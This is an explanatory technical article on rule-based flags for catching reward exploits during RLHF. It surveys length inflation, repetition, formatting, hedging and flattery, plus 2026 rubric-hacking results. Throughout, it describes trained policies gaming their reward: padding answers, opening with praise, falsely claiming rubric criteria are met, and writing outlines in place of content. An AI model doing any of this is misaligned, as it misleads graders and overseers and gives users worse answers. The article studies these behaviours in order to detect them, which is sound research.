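# Length, repetition and formatting rules for catching known reward exploits in RLHF

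## What a rule-based flag measures and the two questions it must answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers collect comparisons between answers, fit a second model to predict those comparisons, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method to several older fields, including economics and optimal control.

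The reward score is only a proxy for what people want, and a language model can raise it without writing better answers. The answers may grow longer, repeat themselves, use more bullet points and bold text, hedge, or flatter the user. A feature that raises the score without improving the answer is a reward exploit. Many known exploits are surface features of the text that a few lines of code can count without new human labels. Interpreting a count is harder, because its meaning depends on where the score comes from.

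### From comparisons to a score

RLHF usually starts from a model already trained on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Sometimes the choice comes from an upvote count or another language model instead. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make a preference pair. The gold preference is the judgement these pairs are meant to capture, usually a careful human choice between two answers.

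A reward model turns the pairs into a number. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score R(x, y). Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)]

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made. The formula doesn't include their reasons. If people picked the longer answer in most pairs, a reward model that did little more than count words would predict most of the choices correctly.

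Researchers call the language model under training the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The quantity that training pushes up is the reward minus a penalty:

R(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The reward model learned from the starting model's answers, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to that training text. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are two common learning algorithms. PPO raises or lowers the probability of each answer in small, capped steps, according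 to whether the answer's reward beat a learned estimate of the expected reward. GRPO drops that estimate and compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

Much recent training replaces the reward model with a judge, a general language model prompted to score answers, often against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). In the experiments in *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the met criteria divided by the total positive weight.

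### Why the score can rise while the answers do not improve

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain the problem as one of compression. People care about truth, relevance, tone, brevity and much else, and the reward reduces all of it to one number. That number still reflects features that are easy to measure and that went along with good answers in the training pairs, length being the obvious example. A policy can also write more words more easily than it can reason better, so training lengthens answers first.

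In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labelers, which avoided paying for large numbers of human labels. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's labels and tracked the gold score while they optimized against the proxy. Too much optimization could lower the gold score. Lambert describes a similar check from 2022, in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one of the reward models, and after about 150,000 training samples the policy's gains stopped carrying over to the other. Neither experiment shows which feature of the answers was responsible, but a surface count might.

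The KL penalty slows this down but does not prevent it, because some exploits add little to the KL divergence. Suppose the starting model opens one answer in a hundred with "Great question!" and the policy learns to open every answer that way. The opening adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the divergence. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used λ = 0.04 for its standard runs, which would make the penalty 0.18 points of reward. The policy will keep the opening if it raises the reward model's score by more than that.

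A stronger grader doesn't solve the problem either. *RLAR* (2026) reports that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30% longer than those of models whose rewards came partly from fixed rules.

### Five rules applied to one answer

A flag is a fixed rule that uses only the text of an answer and either marks it as a suspected reward exploit or leaves it alone. Most flags consist of a count and a threshold. Here is an invented case. Someone asks how to keep basil alive indoors. The starting model's answers to that question average 28 words. After training, the policy writes this:

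Basil is perhaps the easiest herb to grow indoors. It needs six hours of sun, and water when the soil feels dry. You might need a bigger pot.

The thresholds in the table are invented too.

| Feature | What the rule computes | Flag if | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Words, divided by the starting model's average for the prompt | above 1.3 | 42 / 28 = 1.5 |
| Repetition | Fraction of three-word runs that already occurred earlier in the answer | above 5% | 4 / 40 = 10% |
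| Formatting | List markers plus stretches of bold text | 3 or more | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Hedging | Matches with a word list: "perhaps", "might", "possibly", "I'm not entirely sure" | 3 or more | 3 |
| Opening praise | First sentence matches "great", "good" or "excellent" followed by "question", "point" or "idea" | any match | 1 |

In the repetition row, an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words (or tokens, the word fragments that language models process). A 42-word answer contains 40 runs of three words. The phrase "it is important to give basil" occurs twice, and its second occurrence repeats four earlier runs. A hedge is a phrase that expresses uncertainty, and the hedge count depends on which phrases the list includes. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) counts cautious phrases such as "It's crucial" and "important to consider" as hedging. Adding "it is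 important" to the list above raises the count for the same answer from three to five.

Counts also need a sensible denominator, such as answer length. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports on 1,000 preference pairs in which the chosen answer was the politer one. The chosen answers contained 6.05 hedge words on average and the rejected ones 4.43, but the chosen answers were also longer, at 138.5 tokens against 107.2. The rates per hundred tokens are 4.4 and 4.1, so most of the extra hedging comes from the extra length.

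All five rules fire on the basil answer, but they don't distinguish its faults from its useful parts. The compliment is useless and the repeated phrase is padding. But the list separates light from water, which someone with a dying plant may well appreciate, and some of the additional words give the advice about six hours of sun.

### The share of the gain and the wishes of readers

A flag therefore raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is how much of the rise in reward during training comes from the feature. This is the share of gain explained, the fraction of the reward increase that disappears when the feature is held fixed or no longer earns credit. The second is how often the feature makes the answer better for readers, as judged by the gold preference. Reward scores can answer the first question but not the second, because the reward itself is in doubt.

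The two questions need separate answers because length can explain most of a reward gain without most of that gain being fake. Suppose a policy's average answer grows from 100 to 200 words during training while its average reward rises from 1.0 to 2.0. Among answers of the same length, the trained policy scores only 0.2 higher than the starting model, so length explains 0.8 of the 1.0 point gain, or 80%. But when people compare 100 of the long answers with shortened versions, they prefer the long one in 65 cases because it includes a worked example. A developer who penalized length until the 0.8 disappeared would remove something useful from those 65 answers while fixing the other 35.

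A feature can also explain little of a reward gain and still make answers worse. Opening praise, for example, might explain only 3% of the gain while readers prefer the answer without it 95 times in 100. Removing the praise would barely change the reward curve but would improve nearly every answer that contained it.

Although their paper is mostly a case against length, Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize, because longer answers can be more informative. Their concern was that the reward hardly improved in any other way.

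### Three ways of measuring the share

The most direct method is to compare answers with equal feature values. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide, then averaged the reward gains within the buckets, weighting each bucket by its number of answers. This average divided by the total gain is the share of the gain that length does not explain, and length explains the rest. The method assumes that each bucket holds enough answers from both models and that those answers are typical of the rest. If training lengthens nearly every answer, few buckets contain answers from both models, and the estimate depends on a few unusual answers. Singhal and colleagues therefore also ran training with a higher KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together.

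Regression uses all the answers at once. The analyst fits a line that predicts reward from the feature, multiplies its slope by the change in the feature during training, and divides by the total gain. In the invented case above, a slope of 0.008 points per word and 100 extra words would give the same 0.8. This method assumes that the line holds over the whole range and that no omitted feature changes along with the measured one. The second assumption is often false. In the polite pairs from *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, the chosen answers were longer, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the rejected answers did. A regression on length alone would credit length with any reward the model gives for enthusiasm. The usual remedy is to include several features in the same regression, though this corrects only for the features included. *Safety Training Modulates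 Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* does this with hedges, questions and the sentiment of the opening, and adds length as a control.

The last method changes either the answer or how it is graded. An edited pair is two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature, and the difference in their rewards measures the effect of that feature. People can judge the same pairs, so the pairs also help answer the question about readers. Editing assumes that the edit changed nothing else, but it is hard to halve an answer's length without losing content. Regrading scores the unchanged answer again under instructions not to credit the feature, and assumes that the second grading is right.

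Wang, Shi and colleagues trained one policy on answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, then trained it further on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The policy began to claim that its answers satisfied the criteria instead of giving the derivation the question asked for, and the judge rewarded these claims. After 600 steps, keyword and phrase matching flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers, or 75.2%. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers with instructions to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion. The mean score over all 4,096 answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

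About half of the final score therefore depended on the claims. Finding their share of the gain would require regrading the answers from before training in the same way. The score of a policy from the paper's preferred method fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the flag had marked just 1.7% of its answers, and the rest kept their original scores. Even if every flagged answer had been regraded to zero, the score would have fallen by no more than about 0.02. The result shows that this policy rarely used the listed phrases, but it may have found another exploit that the list does not cover.

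### Precision and recall

How far to trust a flag depends on two fractions. Precision is the fraction of flagged answers that are exploits. Recall is the fraction of all exploits that the flag catches. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are exploits, and a rule flags 150 answers, of which 120 are exploits. Its precision is 120/150, or 80%, and its recall is 120/200, or 60%. A flag runs without human labels, but calculating either fraction requires them for at least a sample of answers.

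A rule's precision also depends on how common exploits are. The rule just described wrongly flags 30 of the 800 honest answers, and its precision is 80%. Early in training, when only 20 answers in 1,000 are exploits, the same rule at the same rates would catch 12 of them and flag about 37 honest answers, so its precision would drop to about 25%. Precision measured at the end of a badly hacked run is therefore a poor guide to the rule's precision on ordinary answers.

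Wang, Shi and colleagues encountered the precision problem with a second rule. Another of their policies had started writing outlines of answers, telling the reader to "provide a quantitative example" without providing one. They flagged any answer with at least five bullet points that opened with instructions such as "Discuss" or "Provide". The rule flagged 42.6% of answers by step 896, and regrading cut the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. They warn that the rule can also flag valid procedural advice, such as a recipe.

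Recall failures are harder to notice, because missed exploits don't appear in the count. In the training runs of *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), one policy began inserting stray strings of symbols into its short stories, which none of the five rules above would have caught. Flattery doesn't always involve stock phrases either. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues distinguishes agreement through set wording, such as "you're right that", from answers that build the user's case and leave out the evidence against it. A phrase list can catch only the set wording. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs in which the exploitative answer keeps the good answer's length, structure and register. In its professional subset, which covers law, policy and compliance, the exploitative answers average 1.01 times the length of the good ones, so a word count can barely separate them at any threshold.

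## Length in three RLHF training runs from 2023

Researchers had noticed by 2020 that answers grow longer during RLHF, but they mostly treated this as a side effect of PPO. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the reward gain came from length. Their models are now small and old, but *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) still cites the work as the clearest earlier example of an apparent gain in quality that was mostly a gain in length.

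### The three runs

The experiments used supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, and three public preference datasets about helpfulness. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons between two answers to an open-ended question. Stack contains technical questions from the Stack Exchange forums, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred, and the experiments used 100,000 of its pairs. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs and involves no human choices. A language model wrote both answers in each pair under different instructions, such as to be unhelpful, and the instructions determine which answer counts as preferred.

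For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model, ran PPO against it for 150 to 200 steps, and sampled answers to 500 held-out prompts. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. They capped answers at about 256 tokens, so nearly every Stack answer must have reached the cap after training. Some of the published examples break off mid-sentence.

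### Calculating the non-length reward gain

The reward rose in all three runs. As described earlier, the researchers separated out the effect of length by comparing answers within 20-token buckets. With n_b for the number of answers that bucket b holds from the two models together, the formula is:

non-length reward gain = Σ n_b × (trained average in b − starting average in b) / Σ n_b

An invented case with 100 answers from each model and only two occupied buckets shows how it works.

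| Bucket | Starting model | Trained model | Difference | n_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–119 tokens | 90 answers, average reward 0.0 | 20 answers, average reward 0.1 | 0.1 | 110 |
| 200–219 tokens | 10 answers, average reward 1.0 | 80 answers, average reward 1.1 | 0.1 | 90 |

The starting model averages 0.10 over all its answers and the trained model averages 0.90, so the total gain is 0.80. Within each bucket the gain is only 0.1, so the non-length share is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. The other 87.5% comes from moving answers from the short bucket to the long one.

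The real runs gave these figures:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Share explained by length | 98.0% | 46.6% | 72.8% |

Length explains nearly all of the gain on WebGPT (98%), almost three quarters on RLCD and a little under half on Stack. The paper's text gives a range of 70% to 90% for WebGPT and RLCD together, which leaves out WebGPT's 98%. The printed gains are rounded, so dividing them gives slightly different shares, such as 2.4% of the WebGPT gain not explained by length.

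The 98% may be unreliable because a few answers can change this kind of estimate substantially. In the invented case, the starting model's average in the long bucket rests on ten answers, but the bucket carries 45% of the weight. If those ten answers had averaged 0.6 instead of 1.0, the total gain would rise only from 0.80 to 0.84, but the difference in the long bucket would rise to 0.5 and the non-length share would go from 12.5% to 33%. WebGPT is similar because its average length more than doubled and few buckets held many answers from both models.

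Singhal and colleagues repeated the runs with the KL penalty λ tripled from 0.04 to 0.12. On WebGPT this kept the average answer at 120 tokens, close to the starting model's 100. The total reward gain shrank to 0.20 and the non-length gain was 0.03, a share of 15.1%. About 85% is therefore the better supported figure for length's share of the gain on WebGPT, although that run gained only a quarter as much reward as the original run. The higher penalty helped less on Stack, where answers still averaged 250 tokens and the non-length share was 56.5%. On RLCD the non-length share was 19.1%.

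These shares are best read as approximate. The average rewards listed elsewhere in the paper imply total gains of 0.70 on WebGPT, 0.69 on Stack and 1.10 on RLCD. Dividing Stack's non-length gain of 0.48 by its total of 0.69 gives a non-length share of about 70% instead of 53%.

The buckets also mix answers to different prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference data determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. If the starting model's long answers came mostly from prompts where scores happen to be high, some of the apparent effect of length would be an effect of the prompts.

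A low share for length in the Stack run doesn't show that the reward model gave little weight to length. The starting model's answers were already near the length cap, so the policy had little room to earn reward by writing more.

### Training on length alone

The next experiment threw out the learned reward and paid the policy for length:

R*(y) = 1 − |length of y / L − 1|

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens earns a reward of 1, and an answer half as long or one and a half times as long earns 0.5. The reward depends only on length, but the KL penalty still keeps the policy near the starting model. For comparison, the researchers also sampled eight answers from the starting model, without training it, and kept the longest.

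The comparison uses the simulated raters from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a set of OpenAI models with varied prompts that stand in for crowdworkers. Each cell below gives the average answer length and how often the raters preferred the trained model's answer over the starting model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
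| PPO, length only | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| PPO, length only, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

The learned reward was fitted to thousands of human choices, while the length formula ignores the words in a response. With 500 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 2.2 points, so the table shows no clear difference between the two in any of the three settings.

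Two policies can have equal win rates against a weak opponent and still differ in quality. When the raters compared the two kinds of PPO answer directly, the length-only policy won 48% of the time on both WebGPT and RLCD, close to a tie, but only 43% of the time on Stack, a significant loss. This fits with the bucket analysis, in which Stack had the largest non-length gain.

A preference for longer text among raters doesn't fully explain the last row of the table. If it did, keeping the longest of eight samples should have worked at least as well as training. On WebGPT, this method produced longer answers than length-only training (141 tokens against 118) but won 48% instead of 56%. On RLCD, the longest samples averaged 117 tokens and won 52%, while the trained policy averaged 98 tokens and won 64%. So PPO changed something besides length, even though the reward was only for length.

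Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetition and rambling are easy ways to lengthen an answer, but they would probably take the policy far from the starting model. A policy that has to write more while staying close may add description instead. The runs without the penalty support this on RLCD, where the answers got longer and nearly all of the improvement vanished. The evidence from WebGPT is weaker, because answers also got longer but the lead over an even split only halved, from six points to three, and a change that small could be chance. On Stack the penalty made almost no difference. Another possible explanation is that the longest of eight random samples is often off topic, which would make longest-of-eight a poor test of the value of extra length.

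Either way, length explains the whole of the length-only reward by construction, and the raters still preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's.

### How a slight preference became a strong correlation

The labels are only slightly biased towards longer answers. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with 55.7% of the labels on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models are much more biased. Singhal and colleagues sampled sets of eight answers and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each set. The average was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, where 1 would mean reward rises in a straight line with length.

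The reward model trained on WebGPT had the strongest correlation between score and length, even though WebGPT's labels showed the weakest preference for longer answers. This is possible because the correlation measures how closely the scores follow length, however little they vary. Suppose a reward model learned from WebGPT only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it would score the longer answer just ln(55.7/44.3), or about 0.23 points, higher. Since nothing else would affect its scores, they would follow length almost perfectly, and PPO could raise them only by making answers longer.

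The WebGPT reward model predicted 61.5% of held-out labels correctly, about six points better than picking the longer answer. The Stack model reached 70% and the RLCD model 80%, about 10 and 17 points better than the same baseline. When the researchers tracked individual training pairs, they found that the reward models failed to learn most of them, and they suggest that the length bias is a symptom of this failure. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

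Several other results suggest that the growth comes from the reward and the preference data rather than from PPO. In an *AlpacaFarm* experiment without reinforcement learning, a reward model picked the best of 16 samples from a fixed policy, and the average answer grew from 278 to 570 characters. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, also lengthened answers in tests by Singhal and colleagues, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack, and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

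They also fitted a reward model to Anthropic's harmlessness data, in which a refusal is often the preferred answer. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not make answers longer, though they began to look strange in other ways. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data together and found a strong positive correlation between length and score across 4,000 answers. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which answers are preferred in the training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some newer reward models give long answers lower scores on grade-school math problems.

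### Penalizing length

An obvious remedy is to charge the policy for length. Singhal and colleagues added a term to the reward:

R′ = R + (1 − length / N) × σ

N is roughly the starting model's average length in tokens, and σ is a running average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch. The penalty leaves the reward of an N-token answer unchanged, and every further N tokens lower it by σ. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training with this penalty or with variants that penalized only tokens beyond a threshold. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average length from 94 to 72 tokens, but the simulated raters preferred the resulting answers to those of standard PPO only 44% of the time.

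Another remedy excluded answers above a length limit from the updates. It failed to converge on Stack and RLCD. The researchers take this as a sign of how much PPO depended on length. The failures are consistent with that, but a penalty of the wrong size can also stall training.

Later work shows that a length penalty can shorten answers as intended and still do damage that a word count would not detect. Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, against a more recent reward model. They deducted up to eight points of reward per 100 tokens. At the highest setting, answers averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 in runs without the penalty. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with no answer options, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence in its answers rose from 80% to 84%. The runs without a penalty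 showed neither change.

Uncontrolled length growth still occurs. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto. With a reward rescaled to discourage length, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. At least in that setting, a policy could score much higher without writing longer answers.

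Reward scaling, one of the 2023 remedies, also gave a more encouraging result. It subtracts a running average from each reward and divides by the running spread, with no term for length. On WebGPT it cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and raters preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time. So about 100 of the tokens that standard PPO added did not measurably improve the answers. Reward scaling did worse on the other datasets, where its win rate against standard PPO was 46% on Stack and 41% on RLCD.

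### Balancing the preference data

Since the bias enters through the reward model, Singhal and colleagues also tried to remove it there. They grouped the preference pairs by how much the two answers differed in length, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer more often than it was 20 tokens shorter, they randomly dropped pairs of the more common kind until the numbers matched. After this, picking the longer answer predicts the labels no better than chance.

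A second method, random pairing, is meant to teach the reward model that relevance matters more than style. It adds examples in which an answer to the question is preferred to an answer to a different question. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out labels, then the correlation between its scores and length.

| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
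| Length-balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairings added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation, but the resulting reward model was barely better than chance, and the researchers did not train a policy on it. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, so the reward model must have learned other features that go along with length, and balancing the pairs does not address those.

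Stack was the setting where balancing the reward model worked. PPO against the balanced model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model and 257 for standard PPO. The simulated raters preferred these answers to standard PPO's 57% of the time. The balanced reward model was less accurate than the standard one, at 61.9% against 70%, but the held-out labels are also biased towards longer answers, so part of the standard model's higher accuracy came from sharing that bias. Accuracy on these labels was therefore a poor guide to which reward model would train the better policy.

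The Stack answers may not have improved because they were shorter. The policy trained with random pairings wrote answers averaging 256 tokens, as long as the standard ones, and still beat them 58% of the time. A better reward model may have caused the improvement in both runs, with brevity only a side effect in the balanced run.

### Were the longer answers better?

The main objection to treating all this length as an exploit is that longer answers often contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits the perceived quality of an answer into desirability, which does not depend on length, and information mass, which grows with length. In its human evaluation, GPT-4 answers written to be concise won 10.8% of comparisons with a benchmark's standard answers, and detailed ones won 61.6%. When the standard answers were of similar length, the concise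 answers won 29.6% and the detailed ones 56.0%. Matching the lengths closed about half of the gap, but people still preferred the detailed answers.

The simulated raters raise a separate doubt, because they may share the bias under investigation. *AlpacaFarm* found that they chose the longer answer 64% of the time, close to the 62% for the crowdworkers they imitate. (Public leaderboards have since adopted length corrections, and *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that AlpacaEval's correction raised its agreement with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.) Raters that match humans on average can still misjudge a trained policy. When *AlpacaFarm* tested PPO on simulated preferences, the win rate against a fixed reference model rose from 36.7% to 46.8% according to the simulated raters, but human raters gave the trained policy 43% and the starting model 44%.

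Singhal and colleagues concede that their raters may favor length, and they partly answer the objection. A bias towards length should have helped the longer answers, so it can't explain why the raters preferred the 148-token Stack answers to the 257-token ones, or why they saw no advantage in WebGPT answers of 230 tokens over answers of 128. Nor can it explain why length-only training beat longest-of-eight, which produced longer answers. But it could have inflated the 58% and 63% win rates of standard PPO over the starting model, whose answers were much shorter. No people compared the answers in any of these tests, and nobody counted how many of the added sentences contained something useful.

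The published examples show why that count would matter. On a WebGPT prompt about which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then spent several more sentences explaining why the magnet wouldn't work on the other mixtures. On another prompt, about why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy kept the point about muscle control, added medical conditions and lifestyle changes, and concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. A length flag would mark both of the trained policy's answers, including the correct one about the magnet.

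## Length under the reward models and rubrics of 2026

In the 2023 runs, longer answers usually earned more reward. Developers have since tried to remove this bias from their preference data, and several newer reward models now score padded answers lower. But rubrics have created a new incentive for policies to write long answers. Whether extra length is suspicious therefore depends on which reward model or rubric produces the score.

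### Padding correct answers to math problems

The clearest evidence of a reversal comes from *One Bias After Another*, which tests five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems whose solutions can be made longer and stay correct. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then kept one correct and one incorrect answer for each problem. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct answer to be at least two to three times as long, which raised the average to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

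| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Padded correct answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The older, smaller DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length. It picks the padded correct answer 84% of the time because that answer is longer. To check this, the researchers removed the direction in the model's activations that separates long answers from short ones, and accuracy on the padded answers fell to 46.6%.

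The four newer models are biased against long answers. AllenAI's model scores a short wrong answer above a padded correct one 44% of the time, compared with 19% when the correct answer is also short. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers of these models curated the training data to remove a preference for verbose answers. Some of the drop in accuracy may be justified, because the rewriting that padded the correct answers could have introduced mistakes. But removing the length direction recovered most of the lost accuracy for three of the four models (AllenAI's rose from 56.2% to 75.5%), so the padding itself is probably the main cause.

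Flagging long answers makes sense when extra words raise the score, as they do under the DeBERTa model. Under AllenAI's model, padding a math solution lowers its reward, so if a policy's solutions grow longer during training, the reason is probably something other than padding for reward. The exploit to expect under that model is a short wrong answer, which a rule that flags only long answers will miss.

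The newer reward models penalize padding, but this hardly shows up among ordinary answers. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each GSM8K problem, the average correlation between length and score among answers to the same problem was between −0.02 and 0.03 for the newer models, compared with 0.30 for DeBERTa. A policy whose answers vary only as much as these would gain almost no reward from the newer models by changing their length.

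Other rewards favor short responses much more strongly. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected reward, and developers normally discard it after training. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) froze a critic trained on math problems and used its estimate of the chance of success as the reward. The critic gave longer solutions lower scores, which is partly justified because they are wrong more often. But length and score still had a correlation of −0.43 among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, over 16,384 solutions. A policy trained on the raw score stopped reasoning altogether.

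Li and colleagues then corrected the score for length, estimating the correction separately for correct and incorrect solutions so that it would not remove the justified part of the difference. With a continuous score, the policy still drifted towards longer or shorter solutions, depending on the strength of the correction. Converting the corrected score to pass or fail stopped the drift, because changing the length of a passing solution does not raise its reward.

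### Rubrics that reward coverage

Longer responses can still score higher under a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. The judge in their main example, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 92% of verdicts on individual criteria, so grading errors are unlikely to explain much of the result.

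The panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) compared answers from before and after training on 500 prompts. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it compared whole answers without the rubric. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 overall. Its answers had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

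The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% depends on the answer being free of errors or unwanted content. A policy can therefore try to earn more reward by adding sentences, with little risk of losing points. During training, the weighted share of these "presence" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with safety disclaimers gaining the most. The share for criteria about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. For a given prompt, longer answers tended to meet more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.525), but length had no relation to the criteria about errors and unwanted content.

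The panel's preference for the starting model should be discounted somewhat because the overall rating was partly a judgement about length. Panel members were told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The separate fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss.

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained on science prompts and repeated the medical and science runs with GPT-4o-mini, a less accurate judge. The changes in overall rating below come from a comparison of all four runs, so the medical figure differs slightly from the one above.

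| Prompts and training judge | Growth in answer length | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

Within each subject, the run whose responses grew more in length also lost more quality. The pattern doesn't hold across subjects, because responses in the science run with the weaker judge grew less than those in the medical run with the stronger judge, but their quality fell more. A length ratio can show that something has changed, but it doesn't measure the harm.

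### Would shorter answers have been better?

Length might be the cause of the damage or only a by-product. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this with Qwen3-4B and medical rubrics. Training made the model's answers four times as long and raised its score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria held out of training, which check whether an answer gets the main decision right for the patient. In response to "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

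Cutting answers by 42% left the physicians' score where it was. Changing how the criteria added up worked better. When the researchers grouped the same criteria, word for word, and gave credit only if a whole group was satisfied, the policy recovered about a third of the loss. In the usual sum, a policy can miss the crucial decision and make up the points with easy extras. Small edits to the untrained model's answers showed how cheap this is: naming an additional item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. (A paraphrase that kept the meaning moved it by about one point.)

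The shortening test can't show what would happen at the original length, because an answer four times that length is still 2.3 times the original after a 42% cut. Together with the grouping result, though, the test suggests that a length flag would have given useful warning of the problem in this run, while a length penalty would have left most of it in place.

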